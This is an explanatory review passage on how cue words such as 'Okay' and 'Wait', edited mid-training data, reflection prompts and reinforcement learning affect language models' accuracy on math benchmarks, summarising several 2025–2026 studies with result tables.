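"Okay" has no obvious connection with mathematics, but it opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in Olmo-3-7B's mid-training data, which the developers released. Mid-training is a late stage of pre-training. To test whether these examples gave the word its effect, Wang and colleagues repeated mid-training with edited data, mostly using 10 billion tokens instead of the original 100 billion.

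In the first edit, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" everywhere. In the second, they also replaced the label "Question:" in many short question-and-answer texts with "Okay,". The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 when the reply began with a period, a blank line and the word shown:

| Training data | No cue | "Okay" | "Chicken" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.8% | 31.9% | 2.4% |
| "Okay" replaced with "chicken" | 23.3% | 38.3% | 37.2% |
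| The same, with "Okay," also replacing "Question:" | 26.7% | 0.2% | 40.1% |

One problem asked for the factors of ab + 5b + 2a + 10. With the original data, the model continued "Chicken" with an invented problem about chicken nuggets. After the first edit, it wrote "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and solved the problem. "Okay" kept its effect after this edit, probably because the model had already learned the association earlier in pre-training. The second edit removed the effect, and the model continued "Okay" with a new question. When Wang and colleagues made the first edit to all 100 billion tokens, "Chicken" reached 76.9%.

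The cue's meaning therefore has little to do with its effect. But the model still does real work after the cue, because it has to find the factors. This supports the claim that a prompt triggers an existing ability, because training can attach that ability to almost any word.

Another opening produced only the appearance of reasoning. When Olmo-3-7B's reply began with "Problem", the model's internal states became more similar to those for training texts about how to reason. In one reply, it restated the task and listed the steps of a "Fine-grained rationale", but never calculated the answer. Accuracy with this opening was 6.3%.

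### "Think duck duck goose"

Wang and colleagues then tested an instruction in the prompt, with nothing prefilled. They replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout the 10 billion tokens and trained the model again:

| Instruction | MATH-500, original data | MATH-500, edited data | GSM8K, original data | GSM8K, edited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Think step by step" | 12.2% | 14.9% | 9.5% | 16.0% |
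| "Think duck duck goose" | 6.4% | 16.5% | 4.2% | 18.8% |

After the edit, the nonsense phrase worked about as well as the usual one. So an instruction such as "Think step by step" may work partly because the model has learned to associate it with worked solutions, and only partly through its meaning.

Part of the rise in accuracy with "duck duck goose" may have nothing to do with the new phrase, because accuracy also rose with "Think step by step", which the edit had removed. Testing a third phrase that was not in the training data would have shown how large that part is. All the scores are also low because training was shortened.

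The result applies best to general encouragement. An instruction to check that the bat costs exactly $1.00 more than the ball specifies which condition to test. An arbitrary phrase could not replace that instruction unless the model had learned in training what the phrase meant.

### Where the cue comes, and in which model

Wang and colleagues found that "Okay", the cue from the start of Olmo-3-7B's replies, lowered accuracy when inserted later in a reply, where a revisiting cue would appear. They tested it at the beginning of different paragraphs. In the first or second paragraph, it raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 38% to between 69% and 71%. In the third to sixth, it lowered accuracy to between 23% and 30%. At every position, the model's internal states at first became more similar to those for reasoning examples in the training data, but this similarity lasted through the next 128 tokens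 only after an early insertion.

Late cues are not always harmful, since "Wait" often led models to correct an error that Tsui had planted in their replies. The two words may have different effects because "Okay" typically opens a piece of reasoning and "Wait" interrupts one. Tsui also tested instruction-tuned models, and only on faulty replies.

The large gains may not carry over to instruction-tuned models, because these already tend to write out their working. Wang and colleagues gave several of them a similar cue, a blank line and "Okay", on MATH-500:

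| Model | Without cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 92.1% | 93.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think (reasoning model) | 96.5% | 96.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking off | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, thinking off | 87.3% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking on | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, thinking on | 96.8% | 96.8% |

Only the hybrid models with thinking turned off gained much, and their replies became about twice as long. The same models gained nothing with thinking turned on. They had been trained to use a thinking mode, and the cue may have partly activated it.

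The effect also depends on what a model learned in pre-training. None of the tested openings worked on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, whose accuracy stayed at or below 2.0% with the main prompt. Four worked examples in the prompt raised its accuracy to 18.7%, but adding any of the cues lowered it. Olmo-3-7B and SmolLM3-3B, the two models that Wang and colleagues retrained on edited data, both learned from synthetic reasoning examples that repeatedly begin with the same few words, which may make their cues unusually strong.

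### Reflective words before and after reinforcement learning

In early 2025, DeepSeek's R1-Zero attracted attention because it seemed to learn to reconsider its own work, using phrases such as "Aha" and "wait". DeepSeek had trained it by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave that base model 500 mathematics questions and found that it already wrote such phrases. In an answer about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

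R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but Liu and colleagues found that this did not necessarily mean higher accuracy. They also point out that the increase in reply length during training may not reflect deeper thought. GRPO, the training method behind R1-Zero, divides each reply's learning signal by its length. A wrong reply of 4,000 tokens therefore receives a quarter of the penalty per token of a wrong reply of 1,000 tokens, which favors longer wrong replies.

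Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *EDGE-GRPO*, tested the value of reflection more directly by searching replies to mathematics problems for phrases such as "check again". In most models, replies with such phrases were clearly less accurate than the model's replies overall. Two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning were exceptions. Fine-tuning another model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on 1,000 long reasoning examples brought the accuracy of its reflective replies close to its overall accuracy.

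The lower accuracy doesn't prove that reflection did harm. A model may write "check again" mainly when a problem is difficult or its reasoning has already gone wrong, so a fair comparison would have to hold the problem constant.

The second test avoids some of this difficulty. Zhang and colleagues added one of four phrases to wrong answers only: "Wait!", "Hmm", "Let's check it again!" or "Something is wrong here". The last phrase was therefore true every time. Most of the models then corrected fewer than 5% of their answers, and even those trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning corrected fewer than 10%. These rates are close to those that Tsui measured for models' own errors. A reflective phrase can therefore lead a model to recheck its answer, but the recheck rarely finds the error.

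### Reasoning models also mostly confirm their answers

Training on reasoning doesn't remove the problem. *First Try Matters* examined eight reasoning models on five sets of math problems, with 3,427 replies per model. A language model marked every place where a reply reached a possible answer, and human reviewers accepted 94% of a sample of these marks. The text between consecutive possible answers counted as a reflection.

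More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Depending on the model, the text after the first answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

The 2% figure understates the effect of reflection because it is a share of all reflections rather than of wrong answers. Suppose 70% of first answers are right and reflection raises this to 73%. The net gain is then 10% of the wrong answers, even though most reflections had no error to fix. A reply can also contain several reflections on the same answer, which lowers the percentage further. Still, a gain of a few points is small when reflection uses up to half of the tokens.

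Training on reflective examples can make a model better at solving problems without making it much better at correcting itself. *First Try Matters* trained models on reasoning examples cut off after the first, second or later possible answer, up to the sixth, keeping the number of training tokens the same. Averaged over Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy was 4.05 points higher with six possible answers per example than with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of these points, and better corrections for only 0.3. The paper suggests that the longer examples help by showing several ways of solving the same problem.

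Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, sorted 277,534 steps of mathematical reasoning, most of it from DeepSeek-R1, into 17 types to see what the reflections contain. Human experts labeled 9,841 steps, and a language model labeled the rest. When the models reflected, they mostly checked whether their work so far was right. They much more rarely identified why an attempt had failed or changed their approach because of it.

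The checks after a first answer achieved almost nothing. DeepSeek-R1 corrected five wrong answers, but only by changing their format. QwQ corrected none and turned three right answers into wrong ones.

Successful replies restated earlier results and conditions more often than failed ones. In one failed reply, DeepSeek-R1 listed two conditions that a solution had to meet but then discussed only the first. Restating a condition is less conspicuous than self-correction, but it keeps the condition close to the reasoning that depends on it. Verification-First may help in a similar way, by bringing up a condition the model missed.

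A newer model, MiniMax-M2, checked its work more effectively than the earlier models. Checking was associated with right answers in its replies but not in theirs. Like them, though, it rarely looked for the cause of a mistake.

### Richer reflection on 62 failures

Chen and colleagues then tried to produce the missing kind of reflection. They took 62 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer, and cut the reasoning off after that answer. They used instructions and worked examples to have the models identify the cause of the failure, consider what would have happened otherwise and adjust their strategy. The models then corrected 43 of the 62 answers (69%).

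This is far above the rate in the *EDGE-GRPO* tests, which suggests that the content of a reflection matters more than an expression of doubt. But Chen and colleagues describe no condition in which the model simply tried again from the same point, so luck or extra computation may explain some of the corrections. As in the tests with oracle labels, the model revised only wrong answers, so the result doesn't show how many right answers the same instructions would make wrong. The models were also trained to reason, so the result may not hold for models that weren't.

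Chen and colleagues also tested whether answers depend on the steps before them, using ten questions that a model had answered correctly. They replaced one step with an incompatible one and had the model write the rest again several times. A step scored high if replacing it usually led to a wrong answer. The average score was 0.41, and it rose to 0.88 after steps that seemed unnecessary were removed.

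So the answers did depend on some of the written steps, which counts against the idea that all of the text is only for appearance. Chen and colleagues interpret the low-scoring steps as redundant. But a step can also score low because the model corrected the replacement, as some models did in Silver and colleagues' experiment, and that would be evidence of reasoning. Part of the rise to 0.88 also comes from the method, which keeps the high-scoring steps.

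### Training the steps of the template

Developers can train a model to verify and revise instead of only instructing it to. SCoRe gives a model two attempts at each problem during reinforcement learning, with a bonus when the second improves on the first. S2R fine-tunes a model on examples of verifying and revising, then strengthens both skills through reinforcement learning.

Chung, Du and Fu (2025), in *Thinker*, turned a template much like the bat-and-ball one into a training exercise with four steps:

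1. *Fast thinking.* The model answers within 1,000 tokens and earns a reward if it is right.
2. *Verification.* It judges the answer with "Yes" or "No" and earns a reward if the verdict is right.
3. *Slow thinking.* If the answer failed, it tries again with up to 6,000 tokens and earns a reward for a right answer.
4. *Summary.* It condenses a successful second attempt into a short solution and earns a reward if the summary reaches the same answer and resembles what it would write in the first step.

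The reward for verification discourages a model from approving everything. A correct "Yes" earns 1 − q and a correct "No" earns q, where q is the recent accuracy of the fast answers. If q is 0.8, always giving the same answer, whether "Yes" or "No", earns an average of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, while a verifier that makes no mistakes averages 0.32. A prompt can tell a model to be strict, but it does not penalize careless approval.

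Chung and colleagues compared this exercise with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions. Across seven sets of problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 27.9% accuracy with the exercise and 24.9% with ordinary reinforcement learning. A model of the same size that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning averaged 49.8% and 45.9%. With the exercise, Qwen2.5-1.5B's fast answers already averaged 26.8%, so nearly two-thirds of its advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning was present before any verification. The trained models also used fewer reflective phrases. As in *First Try Matters*, practice in reconsidering answers mostly improved the first answer.

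### Which decisions reinforcement learning changes

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked where in a reply reinforcement learning makes the difference. On 120 AIME problems, they compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version they had trained with reinforcement learning. The base model wrote each reply, except that wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, the trained model's token was used instead.

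| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.23% |
| The same, with the base model's own first choice wherever the two models disagree | 14.74% |
| Trained model's choice wherever the two models disagree | 18.44% |
| Trained model | 19.32% |

Taking about 4% of the tokens from the trained model recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. That is still around 250 tokens in an average reply of 6,217, and each of them also changed what the base model wrote next. Taking only the opening word recovered 35% of the gain.

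This qualifies the MATH-500 results for the two-token cues. AIME problems are harder than those in MATH-500, so a model pushed early on to write out its working still has more decisions to get right afterward. Olmo-3-7B's results on AIME 2024 fit this pattern.

Even here, training may have drawn out existing abilities more than it created new ones. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems at least once and the trained model solved 61.4%. Reinforcement learning made right answers much more frequent but didn't increase the number of problems the model could solve in that many attempts.

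Few of the borrowed tokens were reflective words. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 successful replies to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. Of the 9,099 replacements in those replies, three-quarters were ordinary changes of wording, and only 2.6% were opening words, pauses such as "Wait" or the prefix "Re".

They then inserted reflective words into the base model's replies by fixed rules. One rule inserted "Wait" wherever the model was about to write a section heading after a formula, a place where the trained model often paused. This reduced accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%. Another rule inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the model's five most likely next tokens, and accuracy was 6.3%. All 282 replies with six or more of these insertions were wrong, although the trained model used the word almost six times per reply. Forcing "Wait" after an "Alright" opening reduced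 accuracy to 0.3%.

These tests covered one small base model and a few rules, so a better rule might work. But where the trained model wrote "Wait" depended on the content of the solution. In one successful reply, the word came just after a total and led to a check for double counting. A fixed rule inserts the same word whether or not there is anything to check, and can interrupt reasoning that was going well.
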